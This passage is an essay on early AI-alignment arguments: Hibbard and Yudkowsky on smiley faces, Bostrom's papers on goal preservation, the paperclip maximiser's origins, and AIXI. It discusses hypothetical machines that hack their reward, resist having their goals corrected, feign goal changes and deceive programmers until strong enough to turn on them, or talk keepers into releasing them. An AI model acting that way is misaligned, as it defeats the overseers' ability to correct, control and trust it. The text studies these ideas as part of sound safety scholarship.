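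On 11 May, Hibbard explained to Yudkowsky why he thought simple values would be enough to start with. He said a baby loves its mother because of warmth, milk, touch and smiles, and as the child learns more about the world, these simple values become connected to a rich set of values about her. He expected a machine that began with simple measures of human happiness to develop in the same way, and to keep up as human values changed. When another subscriber, Durant Schoon, defended the guidelines by saying they were about minds that derive their own values, Hibbard answered that "values can only be derived from values". Yudkowsky could largely have agreed, because although he wanted a Friendly AI to be able to correct even its supergoals, it would judge each correction by values it already had.

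### The smiling faces

On 29 May 2003 Yudkowsky described how Hibbard's machine could get its reward without making anyone's life better. It could use "euphoride", judging by its name a drug that causes bliss, or fill space with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The machine would appear to work while it was too weak to replace people, so its builders would have no warning.

Hibbard answered on 30 May that only a stupid machine would behave like this. An intelligent one, he argued, would have a model of the world in which happiness goes with things like family, freedom and friends, and would try to promote happiness over the long term. He said he enjoyed hearing happiness in his wife's voice, but this had never tempted him to drug her or to replace her with a doll and a tape recording. He added that one could make the same objection to any definition of values tied to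 things a machine can observe.

Hibbard's example of his wife shows less than he thought. He already cared about her as well as about the sound, whereas his machine would start with only the expressions. With a better model of the world, it would learn what usually causes them, but also how to produce them in other ways.

The smiling faces themselves appeared three years later, in a chapter Yudkowsky was drafting for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book Bostrom was editing. Yudkowsky quoted Hibbard's 2001 proposal and asked, "would the galaxy end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces?" He had looked for a journal article to quote because the book's editors wanted him to name people who held the views he criticised.

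On 5 June 2006 Hibbard protested to Yudkowsky that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do and would certainly not be fooled by molecular pictures. He also said he had replaced the proposal. Since 2004 he had favoured two learning processes that never stop. One learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and receives reinforcement when the humans it recognises agree with it. The other learns how to act, and receives reinforcement from the happiness the first detects.

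Yudkowsky replied on 6 June that "The AI *is* the code," whereas Hibbard was imagining an AI that looks over its code and hands it back if the code does the wrong thing. He argued that a young AI cannot make molecular faces, so it never learns that they do not count as smiles. By the time it can make them, correction comes too late, because the programmers' frantic frowns count for little against a vast number of tiny smiles.

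The next day Hibbard asked Yudkowsky whether he was predicting a failure of intelligence or a failure of friendliness. Hibbard now rejected hard-wired recognition, but still thought that long-term human happiness should be the basic value. He asked for a tougher test case, in which the machine would recognise people and their emotions as accurately as any human and would keep relearning how to do so. It would count the dead as maximally unhappy, which would remove any motive to kill unhappy people, and would give unhappiness more weight than happiness.

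In his fullest answer, on 12 June, Yudkowsky argued that an AI can tell two things apart without classifying them as somebody wishes. In his example, the builders show an AI three human smiles, marked as good, and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, marked as bad. Later it meets eighteen new pictures, including two human smiles and three tiny smiley faces. It can easily tell the smiles from the smiley faces. But a rule that counts only the smiles as good and a rule that counts both as good fit the original fifteen pictures equally well, and nothing in the new pictures shows which rule the builders had in mind.

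He compared this to a story about a neural network that the US Army trained to detect camouflaged tanks but that learned to detect cloudy days instead. A network the size of a planet would have made the same mistake if given the same pictures. He thought Hibbard's newer design had the same fault, since the machine might count tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" as human agreement.

In his last reply to Yudkowsky, on 15 June, Hibbard pointed out that people agree almost unanimously that a molecular smiley face is not a human being. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent mind would learn to classify things as people do if it received reinforcement for agreeing with them. In his public *Reply to AIRisk* the same month, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of a "preference for drama over reason". He wrote that an AI clever enough to control the galaxy could not be too stupid to tell a smiley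 face from a human one, since even simple neural networks could learn the difference.

Hibbard was right that builders can train a machine to reject smiley faces once somebody has thought of them. But he never quite addressed the difference between knowing what people value and wanting it. A superintelligence could know that people do not count a molecular picture as a happy person, and still make the pictures because its hard-wired values reward them. Rewarding it for agreement with people is an improvement, because what people think then affects the reward directly, but it also gives the machine a reason to influence what people think.

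In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* of July 2012, Hibbard still thought that Yudkowsky's colleagues were too pessimistic about machines learning human values. That September, in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admitted a different mistake. His machine would maximise its reward by modifying people to make them easier to satisfy. He considered the argument about smiley faces moot after this admission, though he still thought it wrong. No improvement in recognising faces would prevent the new scenario, because the people in it are real and so is their satisfaction. The scenario is much closer to the euphoride of May 2003, which Hibbard had then thought no intelligent machine would use.

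## Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2003

In 1999 Bostrom told Yudkowsky that he would give a superintelligence respect for human rights as a fundamental value. He then wrote two academic papers in which humanity's future may depend on the goals chosen for a machine. *Existential Risks* (2002) lists a superintelligence with the wrong goals among the ways humanity could come to a permanent bad end. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) explains how a machine could have such goals and still be better at moral reasoning than any human.

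### A badly programmed superintelligence

Bostrom presented an early version of *Existential Risks* at a Foresight Institute gathering in Palo Alto in April 2001, the same month Yudkowsky released the draft of his book on Friendly AI. The *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published the paper in 2002. Brian Atkins, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, was among the people Bostrom thanked for comments.

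Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth, or to reduce its potential permanently and drastically, and he sorted these risks into four groups. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly. In a "crunch", people survive but never develop into anything greater. In a "shriek", an advanced civilisation arises but achieves only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", such a civilisation slowly loses the things that people value.

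Bostrom put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth in his list of bangs, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which people may be living. A genetically engineered disease is fifth, and an asteroid impact is tenth. He ranked the bangs roughly by how likely he thought they were to cause extinction, but he meant the ranking as a starting point for discussion. He gave no probabilities for individual items, and said only that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster of any kind below 25%.

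The entry, one short paragraph, describes the mistake of turning a subgoal into a supergoal. In Bostrom's example, people tell the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. The example resembles one Yudkowsky remembered hearing from Minsky.

For further analysis, Bostrom referred readers only to Yudkowsky's "Friendly AI 0.9" (2001). The web address he gave places it inside *Coding a Transhuman AI*, so he was probably using the draft from before May 2001, when Yudkowsky made it a separate work. Bostrom added little to the analysis of how goals go wrong. In 2002 he contributed by including the problem in a general survey of threats to humanity, alongside nuclear war and pandemics, where readers with no interest in AI might come across it.

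Bostrom also gave a reason for getting a superintelligence's goals right the first time. People usually learn to manage dangers by trial and error, but he argued that this cannot work for existential risks because no one could learn from the first failure. The argument applies to a superintelligence only if its intellectual advantage gives it the power to wipe out humanity, which he stated as an assumption.

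Like Yudkowsky, Bostrom thought fiction had led people to fear the wrong scenario. In a note, he called a conventional war between humans and robots of roughly human ability extremely unlikely, although it was common in the mass media. He suspected a "good-story bias", in which people find a scenario plausible because they have often seen it in films. A sudden extinction without heroes or a battle makes a poor film, so people may underestimate how likely it is.

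### Mistaken goals and selfish ones

A superintelligence with the wrong goals can count as an existential disaster without killing everyone. Among the shrieks, Bostrom listed a "flawed superintelligence" that takes over and carries out goals people gave it by mistake. He added in a note that a badly programmed superintelligence that held humanity back forever would normally be a shriek too, since the machine itself would count as a more advanced form of life.

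The next shriek on his list, a repressive world government, requires no programming error. A small group might control the first superintelligence and choose its goals. If the machine became powerful enough to take over the world, the future might reflect "only the idiosyncratic values of the owners or designers". Hibbard raised a similar worry in 2003 about companies and governments, and Yudkowsky replied that accidents worried him much more. Bostrom thought the shrieks he listed had substantial probability and did not rank the two dangers.

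A superintelligence could also get its goals without anybody designing them. Bostrom considered an "upload", a human mind transferred from a brain to a computer. It would keep the original person's values, and it might improve itself until it far surpassed everyone else. If that person was selfish and wanted to stop others from doing the same, the future would reflect one person's preferences. In this case the builders determine the machine's goals only by choosing whom to copy.

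Competition was another possible source of goals. Hall expected competition between machines to favour moral ones in the long run, but Bostrom feared that competition would destroy much of what people value. Uploads and AIs could copy themselves almost instantly, so selection among them would be fast. Those that used some of their resources for unproductive activities, which he called hobbies, would lose ground to those that put everything into growth. Play, enjoyment and perhaps consciousness might disappear. He called his eleven-step argument a "suggestive narrative" and did not claim to have proved it.

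As a remedy, Bostrom proposed giving one agent enough authority to change the terms of the competition, for example by taxing the agents without hobbies. This agent, which he called a singleton, could be a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence, he wrote, again citing Yudkowsky's draft. The design of the first superintelligence could therefore matter for a second reason, since one with good goals and enough power could stop selection from producing bad goals in later machines.

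### Moral thinking and original motivations

Bostrom's 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* takes up six pages of an edited volume, and he described it as a "cartoonish sketch" of a few ideas. It separates two things that people tend to join when they expect a superintelligence to be good.

Bostrom argued that if ethics is "a cognitive pursuit", with correct answers that one can reach by reasoning and weighing evidence, a superintelligence could answer ethical questions more accurately than people can. It would also be better at predicting which policies lead to which results. On that condition, he almost entirely accepted the part of the inference from superintelligence to benevolence that concerns skill at moral thinking.

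In the abstract of *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom granted that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in moral thinking, then wrote that it would be "up to the designers" to specify its original motivations. A tax inspector and a tax evader may know the tax code equally well, but that knowledge doesn't show which of them intends to pay. Similarly, a machine could give excellent answers to moral questions and not act on them.

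If ethics has correct answers, a superintelligent machine may know them, but it still needs a motive to follow them. The inference from intelligence to benevolence works only if knowing the answers supplies that motive. In 2003 Bostrom clearly distinguished moral knowledge from motivation, but he did not discuss the view that moral knowledge moves anyone who has it. If ethics has no correct answers and is a matter of taste or attitude, greater intelligence gives the machine no special moral insight, and there is even less reason to expect it to be good.

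Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon made an objection of this kind in 2021. They argued that because a superintelligence surpasses people in practically every field, including ethics, it would see that killing everyone for the sake of paperclips is wrong and would adopt a better goal. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that being able to consider a thought is different from accepting it. A very intelligent machine can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it is less likely than a stupid one to believe it.

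Häggström applied this to a machine whose only goal is to win at the board game Go. The machine can consider the statement that killing all humans has "negative utility", other things being equal. If it takes "negative utility" to mean winning fewer games, the statement is false, and its intelligence will help it recognize that. A believer in objective morality will object that this is not what the phrase means. Häggström took the objection seriously and left some questions about objective morality open.

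Giving the words an objective meaning does not settle the matter, however. If "bad" means causing more suffering than pleasure, for example, the Go machine can learn that killing everyone is bad, but it has no reason to act on that knowledge unless the knowledge affects its chances of winning. Müller and Cannon's objection requires a moral fact that changes the machine's goals, so it depends on the same premise as the benevolence inference.

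### What Bostrom asserted about arbitrary goals

Bostrom saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose supergoal was to serve humanity, or even one particular person, with no wish to rebel or free itself. He also thought it "perfectly possible" for a superintelligence to exist whose sole goal was "something completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible. The paperclip example later became famous, though he may not have been the first to write about it.

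Bostrom gave very little argument for this claim. The passage appears in a list of ways in which superintelligence differs from other technology, and he introduced the list with a warning against anthropomorphism. The warning is relevant because someone who thinks that a mind would get bored with paperclips, or would resent having to make them, is probably generalising from human beings. But rejecting that generalisation does not show that a mind without those reactions is possible.

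Bostrom's remark that designers specify a superintelligence's original motivations doesn't show that a paperclip-making superintelligence could exist, because he assumes that designers can specify whatever motivations they like. His later argument that a superintelligence would keep its top goal doesn't show this either, because he starts with a machine that already has the goal. The argument supports only the claim that a paperclip-making superintelligence would keep its goal if one existed.

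*Creating Friendly AI*, already available in 2003, contains a fuller argument. In Yudkowsky's model, a mind works out the value of every action from the value of its supergoal, which it takes as given. The same calculation works if the supergoal is making paperclips. Bostrom cited the book to support the advice that the supergoal should be friendliness, rather than for this argument, and his reference list dates it 2003 instead of 2001. Bostrom (2012) made a comparable argument of his own in *The Superintelligent Will*, where he wrote that an intelligent search for plans can serve any goal.

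In 2003 Bostrom included "general wisdom" in his definition of superintelligence. The 2012 paper also defined intelligence more narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. Under the earlier definition, a critic could say that a machine devoted to paperclips would not be a superintelligence, because wisdom involves caring about worthwhile things. Even if the critic were right about the word, a machine that surpassed every human at science, strategy and persuasion would be just as dangerous.

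Bostrom also claimed only that an arbitrary goal was possible, not that it was the most likely outcome, and he hardly explained how a machine would come to have one. He wrote that well-meaning programmers might "make a big mistake" in designing the goal system and produce a machine that turned the Earth, and then growing parts of space, into paperclip factories, but he did not describe the mistake. The calculating device of 2002 is the better example in this respect because it includes a specific error that a programmer could make.

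### Why a machine would keep its top goal

In *Ethical Issues*, Bostrom argued that if a superintelligence starts out friendly, it will stay friendly, or at least will not deliberately stop being friendly. He called the point elementary. He reasoned that someone who tries to turn himself into a person who wants to hurt you is not your friend, because a real friend also wants to go on caring about you.

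He then stated the argument for any goal. Suppose a machine's top goal is X and it is considering whether to replace it with Y. It has to make this decision while its goal is still X. It therefore compares a future in which it pursues X with one in which it pursues Y, and judges both by how much X each contains. Let EV(X | Y) stand for how well X will fare, by the machine's own estimate, if it adopts Y. The machine keeps its goal whenever

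EV(X | X) > EV(X | Y).

If a machine with goal X can choose among many possible goals, it picks the goal g for which EV(X | g), the expected value of X given g, is highest. This is usually X itself, since a machine that keeps pursuing X will normally achieve more of it than one that pursues something else.

Some invented figures show how this works. Two machines are equally intelligent and have the same abilities. One wants to make paperclips and the other wants to save lives. They both consider three goals for the future and agree completely about what each would lead to:

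| Goal from now on | Expected paperclips | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Making paperclips | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Saving lives | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| Half of each | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The paperclip machine ranks the options by the paperclips column. Changing its goal to saving lives would result in 998,000 fewer paperclips, and even the compromise would result in 600,000 fewer, so it keeps its goal. The other machine ranks them by the lives column and also keeps its goal. Neither machine has made a factual error, and better information would only make the figures more accurate.

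The example also shows why moral persuasion may fail. Someone could convince the paperclip machine that morality requires saving lives without changing the number of paperclips in the table. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, asked what a person could say to a machine that was about to turn their body into paperclips. The person could point out an error in the machine's arithmetic, if it had made one. Otherwise, they would have to show that sparing them would eventually lead to more paperclips.

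*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) traces this argument back at least to a 2007 paper by Jürgen Schmidhuber and a 2008 paper by Stephen Omohundro. But Bostrom had published it by 2003, and Yudkowsky had made the same point in 2001, using a comparison to Gandhi and an example of an AI that resists losing one of its three supergoals. Bostrom's version is shorter and more general than Yudkowsky's, because it applies to any top goal and does not rely on the details of one design.

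### When changing the goal would pay

Bostrom wrote only that it would "generally" be irrational for an agent to change its own top goal. There are exceptions, because a machine should adopt a new goal whenever it expects this to serve its present goal better. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gave a simple example. A machine wants to press the left of two buttons as often as possible, but pressing either button makes it want only to press the other. The machine has no reason to protect its present goal, because changing goals is the best way to get the left button pressed.

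Other agents can give a machine a reason to change its goal. Häggström imagined a more powerful machine that captures a paperclip maximiser and can read its goals. The captor orders it to care about ecosystems instead. If the captive refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip it comes across. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The captive rewrites its goal because obeying would result in more paperclips. Häggström noted that refusing might be rational under some theories of rational choice, which philosophers designed partly to resist blackmail.

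A machine might also change its goal to win people's trust. In a story by Miller and colleagues, a paperclip maximiser realises that its programmers are likely to switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would expect it to break the promise once it was safe. So it changes its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want.

As an invented example, suppose the machine would make 1,000 paperclips with its original goal but has a 60% chance of being switched off before it makes any. Its expected output is 400. With the mixed goal it would make only 500, but the chance of being switched off falls to 5%, so its expected output is 475 and it should change its goal. If the original risk had been 50%, its expected output without changing would have been 500, and it should have kept its goal.

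In 2012 Bostrom listed four situations in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals:

- Others can see its goals, and it would benefit from making a better impression.
- Others care what its goals are, and it wants to satisfy or frustrate them.
- One of its goals is about its own goals, such as a wish to become compassionate.
- Part of its goal is expensive to store and very unlikely ever to matter.

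The last case is mostly harmless. If a machine has one goal if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false, it can delete the half that doesn't apply once it has a proof. The third case also fits the formula, because becoming compassionate is already part of the machine's goal.

The two exceptions that involve other agents matter less for the machine Bostrom had in mind in 2003. He thought the first superintelligence might well be "unrivalled" and able to block any attempt to interfere with its goal. Miller and colleagues agreed that a machine far more powerful than everyone else would not need to change its goal to please them. They thought a machine with a few strong rivals would probably make some changes, and one in very fierce competition with equals might give up nearly all of its original goal to survive. This last case is close to the process Bostrom had feared in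 2002.

Even a machine that will later be unrivalled must first get through a period when people could switch it off. Changing its goal during that period helps the machine only if people can at least partly see that the change is real. If they can't, it is better off pretending to change. Miller and colleagues wrote that the best plan for the machine in their story would have been to keep its goal, deceive people until it was strong enough, and then turn on them. This exception should therefore reassure builders only if they can reliably inspect a machine's goals.

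Gallow tested the general tendency by asking whether rationality alone would make some of a superintelligence's choices more likely than others. He assumed that nobody knows what it wants, so he treated its desires as a random draw from all possible desires. He found a bias towards keeping its desires, as Bostrom had supposed, but none towards several other things Bostrom later expected most superintelligences to seek, including resources and their own survival. He thought the results gave at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe. The bias towards keeping desires supports Bostrom's use of "generally", though builders would presumably not choose a machine's desires at random.

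Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) make a more basic objection in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that rationality about means does not require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that has abandoned a goal is not failing to take the means to any goal it still has.

The objection is fair for an agent that simply stops wanting something. Bostrom's argument is about an agent that decides to change its goal while it still has the old one. If a machine that wants paperclips chooses to rewrite itself this way, it chooses something that it expects to reduce the number of paperclips. The objection does show that the argument does not cover goals that fade or shift without a decision. Bostrom had limited his claim to deliberate changes.

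### A definite top goal

The argument also depends on how the machine represents its goals. Bostrom limited it to a superintelligence with a "definite, declarative" goal structure with one goal clearly at the top. Such a machine contains a statement of its goal and uses it to compare options. Yudkowsky's swimming blob, by contrast, has only reflexes, so it has no goal by which to judge a proposed change to itself.

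Bostrom wrote in 2003 that the argument "need not apply" to humans, because they might not have a top goal. He described human motivation as an evolved mixture of competing drives, desires, plans and ideals, whose influence depends on the person's state. In 2012 he gave the example of people who decide to have a child. They may not especially like children, but they predict that they will come to value their own child for its own sake, and they go ahead. It is hard to say which of their present goals this decision serves.

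Readers can easily overlook this condition because the example of the friend comes first, and friends are human. People sometimes try to preserve their values, but they also seek out experiences they expect to change those values. The example makes the conclusion feel familiar, but the argument is about a kind of agent that may never have existed.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out mathematically what else such a machine would need. They imagined an AI that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward between 0 and 1, depending partly on whether it wins. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its goal with a rule that scores every situation as 1. Whether it uses the command depends on how its designers programmed it to evaluate the future.

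One design scores each future situation by the goal the machine will have at that time. Later scores count for less, by a factor of γ per step, so a perfect score at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9. The machine can guarantee the full 10 by replacing its goal with one that always gives a perfect score, and then it no longer needs to win at chess. Everitt and colleagues called this design "hedonistic".

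Another design scores the future by the present goal but ignores how a new goal would affect the machine's later behaviour. This machine predicts that it will go on playing well whatever it does to itself, so it is indifferent to the command and may use it by accident. A "realistic" machine also scores the future by its present goal, but it takes into account how it would behave after the change. It predicts that a successor satisfied with everything would play worse chess, so it leaves its goal alone. Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic machine that begins by choosing optimally will make only harmless changes to itself.

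The chess machine starts with a definite goal in all three designs, so a definite goal is not enough. The machine must also evaluate its options by the goals it holds at the time. Bostrom included this requirement in his premises as a fact about rational agents, but the hedonistic machine shows that it can also be a decision for the designers. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review*, some standard methods of training machines by reward do not meet these conditions.

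Hibbard, who had argued with Yudkowsky about smiling faces, proved a related result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). His machine changes itself only if it expects a strict improvement, and he showed that it will not choose to change its goal. Everitt and colleagues did not need this rule for ties, but they admitted that the good performance of their realistic machine is nearly a tautology, since they defined it as one that evaluates the future correctly. The proofs confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises, but whether a particular machine satisfies those premises depends on how people build it.

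It is similarly difficult to decide what a machine's top goal is. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a brilliant paperclip maximiser could not come to see that preserving ecosystems was worthier, and switch. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never been simply to maximise paperclips, but to make them until it found something worthier by some deeper standard. This answer protects the argument from counterexamples, but it also means that the builders' intended goal is not enough to predict what a machine will keep, because they may have installed a deeper standard without knowing it.

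Bostrom recommended building a superintelligence with an explicit top goal so that its friendliness would last, but a mistaken goal would last for the same reason. He wrote that a superintelligence devoted to paperclips would "resist with all its might" any attempt to change its goal. Everitt and colleagues made the same point about their realistic machine, which resists its designers if they gave it the wrong goal. They added that a machine meant to learn its goal gradually might rewrite itself to stop learning.

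Yudkowsky had tried to avoid this in 2001 by designing an AI that treats its description of Friendliness as a hypothesis. Bostrom did not discuss how builders could correct a top goal after the machine was running. His recommendation suits builders who are confident they have chosen the right goal, but it makes the consequences worse if they are wrong.

### What the goal should be

Bostrom thought the best way to make a superintelligence beneficial was to give it philanthropic values, with friendliness as its top goal. He doubted that confinement would be a safe alternative, because a machine on an isolated computer that could communicate only by text might still persuade its keepers to let it out. He cited preliminary experimental evidence from Yudkowsky's AI Box Experiment of 2002, a role-play in which a person takes the part of the confined machine. The experiment tests whether one human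 can persuade another, so it gives only a rough idea of what a superintelligence could do.

Bostrom left open exactly what friendliness meant and how to divide its benefits. He argued that all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, should get a significant share. If the benefits were vast enough, even a tiny share would give everyone a very long and very good life, so ensuring that everyone got a share might matter more than how large each share was.

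The builders would not have to define the goal in full, because they could ask the superintelligence to estimate how people would judge possible outcomes after thinking for a very long time, with better memories and more intelligence. They could also ask it what they really meant by a request. Bostrom expected this to reduce the danger from careless wording and from their own confusion about what they wanted. He also worried about subtler failures than paperclips, including a "false utopia" that looks desirable today but in which people have irreversibly lost something essential to a good life.

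This proposal makes good use of the machine's superior moral thinking, but people benefit only if the machine wants to answer honestly and act on the answer. A paperclip maximiser might be able to work out what people would want after long reflection and use the answer to deceive them. Bostrom recognised this, and warned that being able to leave many decisions to a superintelligence was no excuse for complacency about its initial goal. In 2004 Yudkowsky made people's reflective wishes the basis of a full proposal for what the goal should be.

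### "With great care, as soon as possible"

After describing how a superintelligence could go wrong, Bostrom concluded that people should build one "with great care, as soon as possible". He reasoned that if superintelligence is feasible, someone will probably develop it eventually, so humanity will have to face the risk anyway. A superintelligence that turned out well could help with other dangers, especially advanced nanotechnology used by armies or terrorists. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive it without this help and then face the risk from superintelligence too.

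Bostrom had given much of this argument in 2002. He thought people probably couldn't stop a feasible technology with great commercial potential from being developed, but they could influence the order in which technologies arrived. He wanted them to delay dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against other dangers, including superintelligence, despite its own risks. He thought getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception was if it was important to reach superintelligence by uploading human minds, which nanotechnology would make much easier.

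Bostrom gave no figures, but hypothetical ones can illustrate his reasoning. Suppose that nanotechnology has a 20% chance of destroying humanity if it comes first, that superintelligence has a 30% chance of doing so whenever it comes, and that a good superintelligence removes the danger from nanotechnology completely. If superintelligence comes first, humanity has a 70% chance of surviving. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and its chance is 80% of 70%, or 56%.

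The calculation assumes that waiting does not make superintelligence safer. If the extra time let builders reduce its risk from 30% to 10%, humanity's chance with nanotechnology first would be 80% of 90%, or 72%, and waiting would be slightly better. "With great care" and "as soon as possible" can therefore conflict, because careful work on a machine's goals takes time. Bostrom's arguments make this work especially important, because he expected a superintelligence to keep whatever top goal it started with.

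Deaths during a delay might also be a reason for speed. In 2002 Bostrom noted that if a desirable future has to include many of the people alive today, a delay of eighty years would be a disaster in itself unless medicine could keep them alive. He did not say whether a desirable future does have to include them. Yudkowsky had given a similar reason for haste when he still expected a superintelligence to find the right goals by itself.

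## The paperclip example: first uses and two meanings

The superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, now called the paperclip maximiser, has become the usual illustration of a powerful machine with a worthless goal. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both wrote about such a machine in 2003, and people have credited each with inventing it. Bostrom attributed the goal to a design mistake, while Yudkowsky later said he had meant a machine whose builders lose control of its goal.

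### Who wrote about paperclips first

The earliest known mention of the paperclip example is in a message from Yudkowsky to the Extropians list on 11 March 2003. He wrote that he would be less disturbed if he thought the hostile AIs he had in mind would have any of "those qualities" except "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He was apparently answering someone who had listed attractive qualities that such machines might have. He did not introduce or explain the paperclips. His readers may have seen the example before, or he may just have picked a silly product.

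Bostrom presented *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* at a conference in Baden-Baden, Germany, held from 28 July to 2 August 2003. Archived copies of his homepage suggest that he put the paper online within days, since it is listed on 5 August but not on 29 July. Yudkowsky's message therefore appeared more than four months earlier.

This doesn't settle who thought of the example first. Conferences usually ask for papers months ahead, so Bostrom probably wrote his in the first half of 2003 and may have started in 2002. But he described the online text as a "slightly revised" version of the printed one, so an early submission date wouldn't prove that every sentence was already there.

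Bostrom's references don't help much either. He cited Yudkowsky on two other points, but nobody for the paperclips. If he had knowingly taken the example from Yudkowsky, we might expect him to have said so, though few authors cite a source for an illustration they picked up in conversation. The two men had been exchanging messages since at least 1999. Both had also written about a machine that uses up the solar system to solve a mathematical problem, and either could have adapted that example to paperclips.

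Yudkowsky believes he wrote an earlier and fuller message. In February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it, probably in the archives of the Extropians list or SL4. He remembered describing how people lose control of an AI's goal, and tiny molecules shaped like paperclips turn out to be the most efficient way to satisfy it. Nobody seems to have found the message. Until about 2000 he still expected superintelligences to discover the right goals for themselves, so the message, if it exists, is probably from 2001 or later.

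More recently, a LessWrong user had an AI model search both archives, and it also found no mention of paperclips before March 2003. But it dated the first discussion of them on SL4 to June 2004, and Yudkowsky was discussing them there on 15 February 2004, so it could have missed an earlier message too.

In February 2018, the writer Sam Harris asked Yudkowsky on his podcast whether the example came from Bostrom. In the transcript that MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) published, Yudkowsky answered, "As far as I know, it's me," and added that it could still be Bostrom. He had asked someone who had looked through the archive of the list where the idea had plausibly started. If it did start there, he said, he was the first to say "paperclips". The example could also have started in a conversation or in Bostrom's drafts, which his claim doesn't rule out.

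Much of the credit given to Bostrom comes from other people. Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, wrote that Bostrom created the thought experiment to expose flaws in how people imagine superintelligence. The encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, has given three accounts. It first said that Bostrom described the paperclip maximiser in 2003, then that he and Yudkowsky discussed it in conversation around that year, and finally that Yudkowsky mentioned it first on the Extropians list. On the evidence so far, Yudkowsky has the earliest dated use, and Bostrom has the earliest known account of how a machine might come to have the goal.

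### AIXI, a machine with no goal of its own

In the same thread in March 2003, Yudkowsky gave a second example, AIXI-tl, which he called "superhumanly effectual, unalterably hostile, and nonsentient". This mathematical design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter is a limited version of AIXI, which *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) described as a model for a "super intelligent agent". The example is useful because AIXI's decision rule is short enough to write down, so one can check where the goal appears in it.

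AIXI acts in steps, receiving an observation and a numerical reward after each action. Its environment is unknown, so it considers every computer program that could have produced everything it has received so far. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. For every possible plan, AIXI calculates the total reward each program would give up to some final step. It then takes the first action of the plan with the highest weighted total, observes the result, discards the programs that predicted something else, and repeats the process.

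Hutter (2007), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a report he had dated January 2003, set out the theory in full. In slightly simplified notation, AIXI chooses the plan p that maximises

Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) × [r_k(p, q) + … + r_m(p, q)].

Here q stands for each program that fits the record so far, ℓ(q) is its length in bits, k is the present step, and m is the last step. The term r_k(p, q) is the reward AIXI would get at step k if it followed plan p in the world that q describes.

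Suppose only two programs fit the record, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter one gets four times the weight, so AIXI in effect treats them as 80% and 20% likely. Plan A would earn a reward of 5 if the shorter program is right and nothing if the longer one is. Plan B would earn 3 in the first case and 10 in the second. AIXI chooses plan B because it is worth 80% of 3 plus 20% of 10, or 4.4, while plan A is worth 80% of 5, or 4.

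AIXI's skill lies in how it weighs the programs and compares the plans. The rewards come from outside, and the rule doesn't specify what they are given for. If a factory owner connected the reward to a counter of finished paperclips, AIXI would search for ways to raise the count, and it would follow the same rule if a hospital connected the reward to a count of recovered patients. Hibbard pointed out in 2006 that reinforcement learning in general, the training of machines by reward, separates a machine's motives from its means of achieving them, and that Yudkowsky separated them too.

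The formula also suggests why Yudkowsky called such a machine hostile. AIXI chooses actions to increase the reward number it receives, whatever its owners want that number to measure. While they control the reward, pleasing them is a good way to earn it. If AIXI could secure the reward for itself, it would no longer depend on them, and they would be a threat because they could still cut off the reward. Moral instruction would not help, because it can change only AIXI's predictions about its rewards.

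In an exchange with Goertzel from about the same time, Yudkowsky recommended AIXI as a test for anyone with a plan for teaching morality to machines. Because Hutter had specified every part of it, nobody could defend a bad plan by promising that a future feature would fix it. Yudkowsky offered to show that Goertzel's approach would wipe out humanity if applied to AIXI, and asked him to count this as a practice loss. Goertzel answered that he hadn't thought very hard about AIXI and understood his own system, Novamente, far better. This is a reasonable defence of Novamente, but it doesn't show whether he would have noticed the same fault in it.

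AIXI itself can never run, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs. AIXI-tl considers only programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t computing steps per decision. It keeps those it can prove never overestimate their future reward, and follows the one with the highest estimate. The computation for each decision grows roughly as t × 2^l. If l is only 1,000, 2^l is about 10^301, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Yudkowsky also thought he had found a kind of problem that people can solve and AIXI-tl can't, so he did not regard AIXI-tl as superior to people at everything.

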